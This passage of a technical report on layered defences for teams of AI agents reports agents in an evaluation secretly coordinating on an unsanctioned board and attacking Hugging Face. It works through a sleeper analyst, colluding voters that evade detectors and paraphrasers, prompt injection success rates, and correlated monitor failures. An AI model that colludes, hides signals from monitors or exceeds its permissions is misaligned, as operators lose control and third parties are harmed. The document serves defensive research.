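Visibility limits work only if agents have no other way to reach what the limits hide. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored.

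According to the technical report OpenAI published the same month, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

The intended topology had no links between agents. A board that all 1,200 agents could read would connect all 719,400 pairs. Anything one agent learned could then reach the rest, so limits that were adequate for separate agents would no longer be enough. The operator's risk estimates would also be wrong if they assumed the agents behaved independently.

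An operator should therefore test isolation instead of inferring it from the configuration. One simple way is to place a harmless random string in one agent's files and search the other agents' records for it. If the string turns up, the agents are connected. Its absence doesn't prove that they are isolated, so the operator should repeat the test with different agents and at different stages of the work. Tran and colleagues' approach of blocking every connection the operator has not explicitly allowed also leaves fewer routes to test, but it can't control traffic that bypasses the sidecars.

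### What the operator still needs to see

Limits on what the agents see should not apply to the operator. If the coder receives only a part number and a quantity, the log should still contain the web page, the analysts' arguments, the votes with names attached, and the coordinator's reasons for approving the order. It should also include the original and delivered versions of any message that a program shortened, and each refusal to deliver a message. Without these records, an investigator can't tell whether the coder ignored a warning or never received it, and a judge that scores the agents has less evidence.

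In SafeFlow's tests, a wider view improved monitoring. The attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 12.4% when SafeFlow could use everything upstream of a step instead of only local information. Chen and colleagues found that a system can limit what messages contain and still keep good records. MIN-Trust records each piece of information's source, time, verification level and hash, a short code computed from its content. With the message filter, investigators could trace 84.2% of the claims in final answers to a source, up from 41.2% without privacy controls.

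A complete log also attracts attackers because it holds all the information that the visibility limits keep apart. Yang and colleagues note that broader oversight concentrates sensitive data and control in one place. Agents should be able to add to the log but not read or change it, and the operator can keep the most sensitive values in a separate store with stricter access. The operator must also decide how to handle encrypted messages, since a monitor without the key can record that two agents communicated but can't check what they said.

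Replacing a secret with its hash may not be enough to protect it. If a unit price is between £0.01 and £1,000, there are only 100,000 possibilities. Anyone who can read an ordinary hash of the price, and knows how the program computed it, can hash every possible price and find the match.

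## What happens when the layers are combined

An operator who uses all four layers hopes that each will catch what the others miss. Whether they do depends on which layers apply to a given failure and whether those layers tend to miss the same attacks.

### Which layer covers which failure

The table rates each layer against the five failures of the purchasing team. It treats a graph fixed in advance and pruning during a run as separate forms of topology control. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence on each layer, and they assume that nobody has compromised the layer itself.

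| Failure | Fixed topology | Pruning | Credibility scoring | Paraphrasing | Visibility limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Partly: longer routes slow the spread but rarely stop it | Partly: stops a flagged agent's later messages, but leaves what others have already read | Partly: cuts the agent's vote, but others still read its messages unless the scheme also blocks them | Partly: breaks attacks that need exact wording | Addressed for agents that never receive the text |
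| Wrong group decision | Partly: can give the coordinator several separate answers | Partly: removes a detected liar, sometimes an honest agent | Addressed if the judge can recognise good answers | Untouched: a false claim keeps its meaning | Partly: sealed answers prevent persuasion before a vote |
| Collusion | Partly: can remove a link that the work doesn't need | Partly: finds open mutual support, but not hidden signals | Partly: lowers scores only after joint failures come to light | Partly: removes signals in wording, but not in meaning or timing | Partly: colluders can't check each other's votes |
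| Private data leak | Partly: fewer agents receive the data directly | Untouched: an honest agent that shares too much looks normal | Untouched: good work is poor evidence of discretion | Untouched: the facts survive rewriting | Addressed, except for facts that reveal a secret in combination |
| Misused authority | Partly: lengthens the route to the privileged agent | Partly: helps only if the cut comes before the request moves on | Untouched: the request arrives from an agent with a good record | Untouched: the request survives as an ordinary sentence | Addressed if labels follow the data and a program checks them before a tool acts |

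When four layers are active, often only two or three of them help against a particular attack. Paraphrasing helps with only two of the five failures, and only two layers could stop an honest agent from leaking a price. No layer fully addresses collusion.

### Three attacks with every layer on

Suppose the purchasing team runs with all the layers on. The retriever can message only the analysts. The analysts can message the reviewer and the coordinator, the reviewer can message the coordinator, and only the coordinator can message the coder. A detector inspects each message before delivery and a paraphraser then rewrites it. The analysts and the reviewer submit sealed votes, which the coordinator weights by credibility score. The coder receives a form with three fields: supplier, part number and quantity.

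An infection begins with the web page that asks for a change to a supplier's bank details.

1. The retriever reads the page and includes the request in its summary. No layer stands between the page and the retriever.
2. The detector inspects the summary. If it recognises the injection, the attack ends here.
3. If it doesn't, the paraphraser turns the request into a plain sentence about the supplier's new bank details.
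4. The analysts repeat the sentence to the coordinator. Both have good records, so their scores give the coordinator no reason to doubt it.
5. The coordinator adds the change to its plan, but the coder's form has no field for bank details, and the attack stops.

The form would have stopped this attack even with every other layer off. But a false price on the same page would get past the form and could send the order to the wrong firm, because it affects the choice of supplier, which the form allows.

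Suppose one analyst is a sleeper that backs the worse of two suppliers, but only on large orders. It does good work on small orders, so all three voters reach a score of, say, 0.74. When a large order arrives, the sleeper's message resembles its earlier ones, so the detector has little to flag. The paraphraser preserves the message's argument. Sealed voting helps because the sleeper can't sway the others before they answer, but its vote still counts. If the two honest voters are each right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the team has a 64% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 90% for three honest voters.

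Once the operator learns that the supplier was a poor choice, the sleeper's score falls. With only three voters, this may not change the result, because the sleeper still breaks any tie between two honest voters with equal scores, however little weight it has left. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the sleeper's vote entirely. The honest voters would then split 32% of the time, and the coordinator could treat a split as a reason to gather more evidence.

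A colluding analyst and reviewer are harder to stop. If both can see the size of the order, they can follow a standing agreement to back the worse supplier on large orders, and their two votes out of three win every time. They don't need to send a signal that the paraphraser could remove, or endorse each other openly, so there is nothing unusual for the detector to flag. Sealed votes stop each from checking the other's vote, but that matters little if they share a goal.

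Credibility scoring can eventually defeat the colluders, but slowly. Suppose the system uses the multiplicative rule from Ebrahimi and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.2, and all three agents start with a score of 0.74. If the judge correctly blames each colluder for half of a bad order and the honest analyst for none, each colluder's score falls by 10%. The honest analyst outweighs the pair only when each colluder's score is below 0.37, which takes seven bad orders in a row. DynaTrust's harsher rule would take two if each agent had already completed ten safe actions, the penalty factor was 10, and the system counted each bad order as an unsafe action. Under both rules, the operator has to wait for evidence about each order, and the colluders can recover their scores by doing good work on small orders.

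### How much four layers let through

The usual case for layering multiplies the miss rates. If four layers each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are independent, all four miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times.

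Now suppose 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all four layers, while the layers miss the other 95% independently. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 = 0.0515, or about 5.2%

That is 32 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the common weakness. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 5.0%, while halving the common weakness would lower it to 2.7% without a new layer.

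A layer that doesn't apply to a failure never catches it. If each layer misses 20% of the attacks it applies to and only two of the four apply, 4% of attacks get through even when the two are fully independent. If only one applies, 20% do. A shared component has a similar effect. Suppose the detector and the credibility scores both depend on the same judge, and an attacker's message fools that judge 20% of the time. The two layers then fail together 20% of the time, instead of the 4% expected if they were independent.

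For two layers, the overlap fits into one formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to language-model safeguards:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is 0, the formula is just the product of the miss rates. Two layers that each miss 20% together let through 4% if ρ is 0, but about 11% if ρ is 0.43.

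A correlation of 0.43 is realistic for two language-model judges. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026; a different Yang from *SoK*'s lead author) measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. It tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed patterns, which a program matched against the text of each action, on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. If failures were independent, two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would both have missed 1.1% of them, but they both missed 5.2%. The fixed patterns missed 13.4% on their own. The patterns and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

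Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers and the patterns plus a judge to about 2.1.

A check's accuracy on its own also poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of patterns cut the fixed patterns' miss rate by a fifth, but caught no dangerous action that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but still caught a few that the judges had let through. Summed over the four possible groups of three judges, the main set of patterns caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat a referral to a human as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the totals are 31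 and 21.

These results come from checks on single actions, against attacks that were not adapted to the checks. They also depend on how well the patterns suit the work. The default patterns missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and database actions they had not been written for. Even so, the results suggest that an operator who already has a language-model detector, paraphraser and judge would gain more from a fixed message format or a permission check than from a fourth model. Using a different model may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

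Layers can also fail together because some attacks are hard for all of them to catch. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges to difficulty, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among most of their safeguards. If difficulty causes part of the overlap, replacing one layer with a different design would not remove all of it.

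Their experiment also shows that the number of layers can be a poor guide to protection. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked each with an automated search. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Another lowered it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. An attack that used fewer resources, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the best safeguard 19% of the time.

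### Four defences tested singly and together

The closest test of a full stack on a team of agents comes from Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. Their six agents analysed financial documents. An orchestrator, which plays the coordinator's part, directed agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The agents ran on three models from 2024, and the researchers reported the highest success rate among the three. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, and added four defences:

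- Message signing attaches to each message a code that only the sender's private key can produce. The recipient checks it against the sender's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a character. Each message also carries a record of its origin and earlier contributors.
- Sanitisation checks every message at an agent's boundary. It enforces a format and a maximum length, and a small classifier looks for instructions hidden in data.
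- Scoped privileges limit each agent to the tools its role requires. The infrastructure enforces the limits, whatever the agent's prompt contains.
- Anomaly detection compares the flow of messages with the expected graph and flags unusual recipients, volumes and sequences.

The attacks took four routes: direct, through a user's input; indirect, through a tool's output; between agents, through messages; and cascading, where the attack took over how the orchestrator assigned or combined work. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope. The baseline's only defence was written instructions to refuse such requests.

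| Attack route | Baseline | Signing | Sanitisation | Scoped privileges | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Indirect | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Cascading | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

On each attack route, one defence provided most of the protection. Signing cut attacks between agents by 91%, sanitisation cut indirect attacks by 78%, and anomaly detection caught 84% of cascading attacks. Scoped privileges stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, although agents could still misuse the tools they had. A team with only its best single defence would have remained exposed on at least two routes.

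Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 31.2% at baseline and 4.2% with all four defences. Weighting the four routes by the number of attack types in each reproduces the baseline figure, but gives 3.2% rather than 4.2% with all four defences. On either figure, combining the defences helped a great deal.

If the defences acted independently, the single-defence results should predict the combined result. For cascading attacks, signing left 18/28 of the successes, sanitisation 22/28, scoped privileges 16/28 and anomaly detection 4.5/28. Multiplying these fractions by the 28% baseline predicts a success rate of 1.3%, but 3.4% got through. On the other routes, the stack did better than multiplication predicts. The success rate was 3.8% against a predicted 6.2% for direct attacks, 4.6% against 6.6% for indirect ones, and 1.2% against 2.2% between agents. The numbers are too small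 to support much, since the gap between 1.3% and 3.4% is only about three of the 150 cascading attempts.

Signing probably looks stronger in this study than it would in a team with a compromised agent, because the attackers controlled content that agents read but not the agents themselves. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a signature doesn't protect against a compromised agent, which can sign its own harmful messages. In the purchasing team, signing would stop an outsider from posing as the coordinator, but the retriever could still copy a hostile request into a summary and sign it correctly. The recipient could catch this only by also examining the record of origin.

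The study covers only some of the layers in this report. Anomaly detection resembles run-time topology control, and scoped privileges are a form of access control similar to a visibility limit. Paul and Nandy did not test credibility scoring or paraphrasing.

### The theorem that no single layer is enough

Chu offers a formal reason for combining defences. The survey divides an agent system into seven levels: the model's weights, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, installed components such as software packages, and governance. A defence is "pure" if its alerts depend only on data at its own level. An attack is localised if it changes data at one level and leaves the data at every other level as it was. The theorem then states that for a pure defence and an attack localised at a different level,

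probability of an alert during the attack = probability of an alert with no attack

If a defence monitors only one level and an attack changes nothing at that level, the defence receives the same inputs as usual and raises alerts at the same rate. For example, a message detector that flags 5% of ordinary messages will also flag 5% of the messages from a model with a dormant backdoor in its weights.

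Nearly all of this follows from the definitions, so its practical value depends on how often real attacks stay at one level. An attack on a team of agents rarely does. The request on the supplier's web page begins in a tool's output, then appears in the retriever's reasoning, in messages and finally in a tool call, and a different defence could detect it at each step. Chu excludes attacks that span levels, defences that read several levels, and effects that agents carry from one level to another.

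The results from the six-agent team were also mixed. Signing left direct and indirect attacks at exactly their baseline rates, as the theorem would predict if those attacks never altered a signature. But it lowered cascading attacks from 28% to 18%, and scoped privileges lowered indirect attacks from 43% to 34%.

Chu concludes that any level without a defence is exploitable in the worst case, because a rational attacker will target it. This holds only if the attacker can reach that level. A supplier who controls a web page, for example, can't edit a model's weights. The theorem still shows that strengthening a detector can't compensate for places it doesn't monitor. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds: isolating components doesn't reveal attacks that work through meaning, attackers can evade monitors, and formal proofs are hard to extend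 to open-ended language.

### Closing every route to the harm

Stopping an attack at one step protects the team only if the attacker has no other way round. Yang and colleagues call the stronger property path closure: the defence has to block every route to the protected outcome. In the purchasing team, a request to change bank details has at least four routes:

- The retriever tells an analyst, the analyst tells the coordinator, and the coordinator tells the coder.
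- The retriever writes a note in the shared notebook, and the coder reads it.
- The coder opens a supplier's specification file that contains the request.
- The coordinator emails the accounts department, and an employee makes the change by hand.

A message detector covers only the first of these routes, and a restricted notebook closes the second. A permission check on the payment record closes the first three, because each ends with the coder trying to change the record. The check doesn't stop the fourth, where a person with the right permission makes the change. For that, the firm needs a rule such as phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

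One open route can undo most of the benefit of layering. Suppose four independent layers cover the messages and let through 0.16%, while only one layer covers the notebook and lets through 20%. If a tenth of attacks happen to use the notebook, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.16% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

An attacker who knows about the notebook will always use it and succeed 20% of the time, so improving the message layers does not lower that rate.

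It therefore makes sense to start from the harm and trace back. A control at the last step before an irreversible action covers every route through that step, so it deserves attention before controls that cover only one channel. This works well for bank details because the harmful action has a clear end point. A vote for the wrong supplier lacks one, because the final order looks the same whether or not the voters reached it honestly.

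### When one layer gets in another's way

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends defences at several stages but warns that one can weaken another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a security–security trade-off, as distinct from the more familiar trade-off between security and usefulness. Most of the conflicts below are inferred from how the layers work, and few have been measured.

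Paraphrasing conflicts with signing because any rewrite invalidates the sender's signature. The paraphraser can instead check the original signature, rewrite the message and sign the new version with its own key. The recipient can then verify that the message came through the paraphraser, but has to rely on the paraphraser to identify the sender and preserve the meaning. An attacker who controls the paraphraser could therefore forge messages from any agent. The operator can limit this risk by storing the signed original, so that an investigator can compare the two versions later, and by passing prices and part numbers in separate fields that keep the sender's signature.

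Visibility limits conflict with credibility scoring because the judge can't divide credit properly if a filter has removed the agents' arguments. Shortening a message can also remove information that a later check needs. Yang and colleagues note that a series of individually valid exchanges can still end in an unsafe action if a summary drops the origin or purpose of the information. Suppose an analyst writes that a supplier can deliver in a week "according to its own website", and the filter keeps only the delivery time. The coordinator then treats an unverified claim as a fact. The filter should therefore keep the source as a label even when it removes the original wording. Letting the judge read the operator's full log solves the credit problem, but makes the judge as attractive to attackers as the log.

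Pruning conflicts with voting, because a vote depends on having enough honest voters to outnumber the mistaken and the malicious. Take again the seven voters of whom two always choose wrongly and five are right 70% of the time. The effect of cutting two of them depends on which two:

| Voters cut | Voters left | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 honest, 2 compromised | 53% |
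| Two compromised | 5 honest | 84% |
| One of each | 4 honest, 1 compromised | 65% |
| Two honest | 3 honest, 2 compromised | 34% |

Pruning two agents can help the team even if one of them is honest, but if both are honest, it can leave the team much worse off than no pruning. An attacker may therefore gain more by making honest agents look suspicious than by hiding. A system can guard against this by refusing to prune below a minimum number of voters, or by replacing a suspended voter before the next decision.

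Credibility scoring relies on lasting identities, which can conflict with protections against infection that work best when agents are short-lived. DynaTrust, for example, restarts an agent to clear its memory, and if the replacement gets a new identity, the system loses the agent's record. The operator could attach the score to the role so that each replacement inherits its predecessor's record, but a compromised replacement would then start with a good reputation it hadn't earned. Keeping separate records for the model, the role and the individual run would reduce this problem, but each record would contain less evidence.

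Each filter, scorer or monitor adds another component that can fail or fall under an attacker's control. If each of five defensive components has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9%. A compromised detector can isolate honest agents, a compromised judge can promote a lying agent, and a compromised paraphraser can change any message. Yang and colleagues report evaluations in which defensive components changed how secure the whole system was, but they found little systematic evidence on attacks against those components. An operator can reduce the damage by not giving one component several of these powers. For example, a detector that flags messages doesn't need to be able to rewrite them.

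Ordinary software errors can also disable a stack of defences. *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defences around an agent's memory. This cut off the reranker, which reorders search results, from the stored memories, and it failed on every question. The program crashed, which revealed the error, and it was fixed before the reported runs. The paper warns that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. A component can also change without notice. In Yang's test, the provider used a different version of the model from the one requested for 50 of the 112 batches of requests to one judge.

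Putting the layers in a suitable order avoids some of the conflicts. For each message, the system could:

1. Verify the sender's signature and store the original.
2. Check that the recipient may receive this information, and remove what it may not.
3. Run the detector on the original text.
4. Paraphrase the free text, leaving exact values in their own fields.
5. Sign the delivered version, with labels for its author and sources.

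This order leaves open the question of who may see everything. The detector, the log and probably the judge still need more information than any agent does.

### What the whole stack costs

Adding layers can increase false alarms because any one layer can block legitimate work, whereas an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. If four layers each block 5% of legitimate messages independently, together they block 18.5%. The actual rate can be higher than the rate calculated from separate measurements. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from results for the individual safeguards. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches the next one.

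Paul and Nandy measured only a small delay. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message and sanitisation took 12, which added 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages, or 4.7% of its usual 4.8 seconds. Anomaly detection ran in parallel and added no delay. But none of these defences calls a large language model for each message before delivery. If a paraphraser took one second per message and the messages had to be sent one after another, the same job would take 19.8 seconds, more than four times as long as usual.

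The sanitiser's classifier had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of jobs with 15 messages would contain at least one false alarm. The study doesn't report how well the team did its ordinary work with the defences on, so the 225 milliseconds may not be their only drawback.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the trade-off in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents collaborate less efficiently and perform worse on their tasks. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues used the phrase in the title of a 2025 paper. The loss comes partly from blocked messages and partly from honest agents having less information to work with, since a filter may also remove another agent's warning.

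No study has measured how much all four layers together reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Teams using DynaTrust completed 99.4% as many ordinary tasks as they did without it, and teams using MIN-Trust's message filter completed 93.3% as many. If the losses multiply, teams using both would complete roughly 93% as many. Adding a paraphraser could leave that figure almost unchanged or reduce it sharply, depending on the task. In the ChatDev test, the number of fully working games fell from 15 to 4 with paraphrasing. The total loss may therefore depend mostly on whether one layer is badly suited to the task.

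This is a reason to apply the layers selectively. Yang and colleagues describe early research that ranks communication links by their importance to security, so that an operator can put the strongest protection on a few of them, although it is unclear how well such rankings apply to other tasks and attacks. In the purchasing team, the link from the coordinator to the coder needs a fixed form and a permission check, but not a paraphraser. A hidden signal could pass through the free text between the analyst and the reviewer, and paraphrasing that text can't break a script. The coder's scripts should reach the reviewer unchanged.

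## Adaptive attackers, recovery after a compromise, and the limits of the tests

Most of the success rates reported for the four layers come from attacks that researchers chose before they tested the defence. A real attacker can see one attempt fail and change the next. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and alters the attack to suit it. Most tests also stop once the attack has succeeded or failed, so they give little evidence on how to repair a compromised team of agents.

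### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences. Once the attackers adapted, they bypassed most of the twelve in over 90% of attempts.

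Attackers improve partly by learning from failure. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts at each of 21 tasks, such as getting an agent to reveal a password. The attacker saw every response, while the defending agent started afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising at the limit.

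Having more attempts doesn't fully explain the increase. On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with just as many attempts but no access to that history won none of 36.

Jain and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked before. These succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other models. A fixed test set also consists of recorded attacks, usually made against some other system, so a low attack success rate on it may show only that those attacks don't transfer well.

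These experiments tested single agents without tools, and someone attacking a team of agents may get less feedback. The supplier with the doctored web page, for example, might learn only whether an order arrived. Memory can also help the defender. In another comparison, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against agents that started afresh and 31% of the time against agents that remembered earlier attempts.

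A defence that usually stops a single attack can still fail more often than not against a hundred attempts, so the number of attempts also matters when comparing defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets resisted repeated attempts.

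### A defence enforced outside the model

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke work on the model or on the text it reads. Progent instead uses ordinary code to check each tool call against rules on what the agent may do and to block any call that breaks them, even if an attacker has misled the model.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. When the researchers adapted the attack to Progent, it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

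The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% means only that this particular adaptation, a single hand-written template, was no improvement. It isn't evidence that adapting an attack makes it weaker. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original attacks, so a competent one should do at least as well as before. Narisetty and colleagues did not try a stronger attack that uses the model's internals to search for effective text. They say their result is consistent with enforced rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish this.

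### Filters or enforced rules

These results bear on a dispute over which defences operators should rely on. Some argue that an imperfect filter is still worth having because it makes attacks take more effort. Others argue that operators should rely only on rules enforced in code.

Supporters of enforced rules can point to the history of SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into fields meant for data. Programmers solved this problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the data, so that the database could not read the data as a command. Narisetty and colleagues note that better detection of malicious input had not solved it. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so they conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model, although they accept that filters have some value as one layer among several.

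How much cost a filter adds depends on what happens after it blocks something. Suppose a filter stops 80% of attempts, and half of the stopped attempts lead the operator to shut the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of success and a 40% chance of ending the attack, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33%

If the operator never responds to blocked attempts, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. If the attacker can buy the same filter and practise on a private copy, the first attempt the operator sees may be one that works. A filter is therefore most useful when attackers can't practise against it and someone acts on its alarms.

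*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a refund and says the department head has approved it. The text doesn't show whether the approval is real, so a rule can either ignore such claims and block honest requests, or accept them and let forged ones through.

One test of injection detectors used pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause, which in only one version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to reply. Two detectors did about as well as guessing at distinguishing the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where chance is 0.5. In a separate test, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant less than 1% of the time, but an adaptive attacker that manipulated the context succeeded 96.7% of the time.

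Training a model to resist injection did not help with these emails either. When the user asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and the trained version replied to 88%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present their impossibility argument as informal, and it depends on the agent having no way to check the claim. The operator can often provide a way. For example, if the purchasing team's software changes bank details only when the accounts system holds a matching approval, the software accepts genuine requests and blocks forged ones. No such record exists for a claim that a supplier is about to raise its prices, so the argument holds in that case.

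Enforced rules can also fail when the rules themselves, or the data labels they rely on, are wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust whatever the user supplies, so hostile text that a user pastes in is labelled as trusted. The deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes them.

None of the four layers falls wholly on one side of the dispute:

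| Layer | What code can enforce | What depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Topology control | Which links exist | Which agent to prune |
| Credibility scoring | How scores change and how votes add up | Whether a contribution was good |
| Paraphrasing | Fixed formats with permitted values | Whether a rewrite keeps the meaning and removes the signal |
| Visibility limits | Access lists and checks on labels | Which sentences are private, and which labels a model assigns |

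An adaptive attacker will aim at the right-hand column. The sleeper agent won the judge's approval without breaking the scoring formula, Dineen and colleagues' agents learned signals that survived paraphrasing, and some attacks on SafeFlow hid the evidence its models needed. The left-hand column is harder to attack directly, but it covers less. For example, the coder's fixed form can't guarantee that the supplier is the right one.

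This suggests relying on code for actions that need permission, such as changing a payment record, and using any filter there for early warning. Votes and advice still depend on imperfect judgement.

### What remains after the source has gone

Stopping an attack from spreading does not repair the damage already done, a problem Yang and colleagues summarise as "containment is not recovery". Suppose the request to change a supplier's bank details got through, and a week later the operator discovers this, blocks the web page and cuts the retriever's links. The attack can no longer spread from there, but the false details are still in the database, a note about them is still in the shared notebook, and the coordinator's plan for next month still refers to them. The coder may also have started a helper agent that holds its own credential.

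Agents that start other agents make this worse. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied what a new agent receives from the agent that created it. They demonstrated four weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and confirmed them with models from five other vendors:

- A new agent could inherit memory without restriction, including any malicious instructions in it.
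- It could use tools and services that its role didn't require.
- Its copy of the memory could become out of date after it started work, because later changes didn't reach it.
- It could shut down another agent that it had no authority over.

Cai and colleagues propose matching rules. A new agent's memory must stay within what its creator chose to pass on, its access must stay within its role, and by default only its direct creator or the main agent may shut it down. These rules limit how much an agent inherits, but they don't check whether that content is safe. If the coder holds a planted instruction and passes on its full memory, as the rules allow, the helper gets it too.

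An agent's authority can go out of date, just as its memory can. Reid and colleagues describe a buying agent that may spend up to $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An operator who revokes a compromised agent's permissions has the same problem if other agents check permissions only when a task begins.

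A hidden instruction may also stay inactive for months. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a case where a later email activates an instruction hidden in shared memory or in an installed "skill" (a file that tells an agent how to do a task). Deleting the email or replacing the model would not remove the instruction. Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of this scenario, but Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

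### Steps towards recovery

According to Yang and colleagues, recovery means finding everything that descends from the compromise, revoking inherited authority, repairing the stored state, and checking that the protected property holds again. It makes sense to pause the team first, and Reid and colleagues recommend giving human reviewers the power to do so. For the purchasing team, the steps would be:

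1. Pause every agent that can act outside the team, and save the logs.
2. Trace what came from the hostile page, including summaries, notes, plans, scripts, votes and helper agents.
3. Revoke the credentials and permissions that affected agents hold or have passed on, and shut down their helpers.
4. Correct or delete the affected memory and records, or restore a copy from before the page entered. Then repeat any vote that relied on them.
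5. Compare every supplier's bank details with a source that the agents can't change, and show the rebuilt team the hostile page in a test environment.

If the operator restores the notebook before shutting down the coder's helper, the helper can write the false details back into it.

Tracing is likely to be the hardest step, because agents rewrite what they read. Provenance labels make it possible, but they will also mark a lot of harmless work. Without labels, the operator has to restore the whole system from a copy made before the compromise, if one exists. If the system saves a copy every day and keeps each for 14 days, an instruction planted three weeks ago is in all of them. An older copy would be clean, but restoring it would erase three weeks of legitimate work.

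Backups need separate protection too. Matsuoka warns that agents with backup credentials can damage the backups, and that restoring a contaminated backup can reinfect rebuilt agents. The operator should therefore keep recovery credentials away from every agent in the team.

Cleaning one part of a system at a time may also fail. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two classes of agent. In each class alone, an infected agent causes fewer than one new infection on average, so an outbreak would die out, but each class also infects the other. The matrix that combines all the infection routes has a largest eigenvalue of 1.092, so early spread sustains itself. Isolating the agents and limiting how long infections persist lowers the eigenvalue to 0.381. The purchasing team could have the same problem if its agents and its notebook reinfect each other, which is a reason to clean both during the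 same pause.

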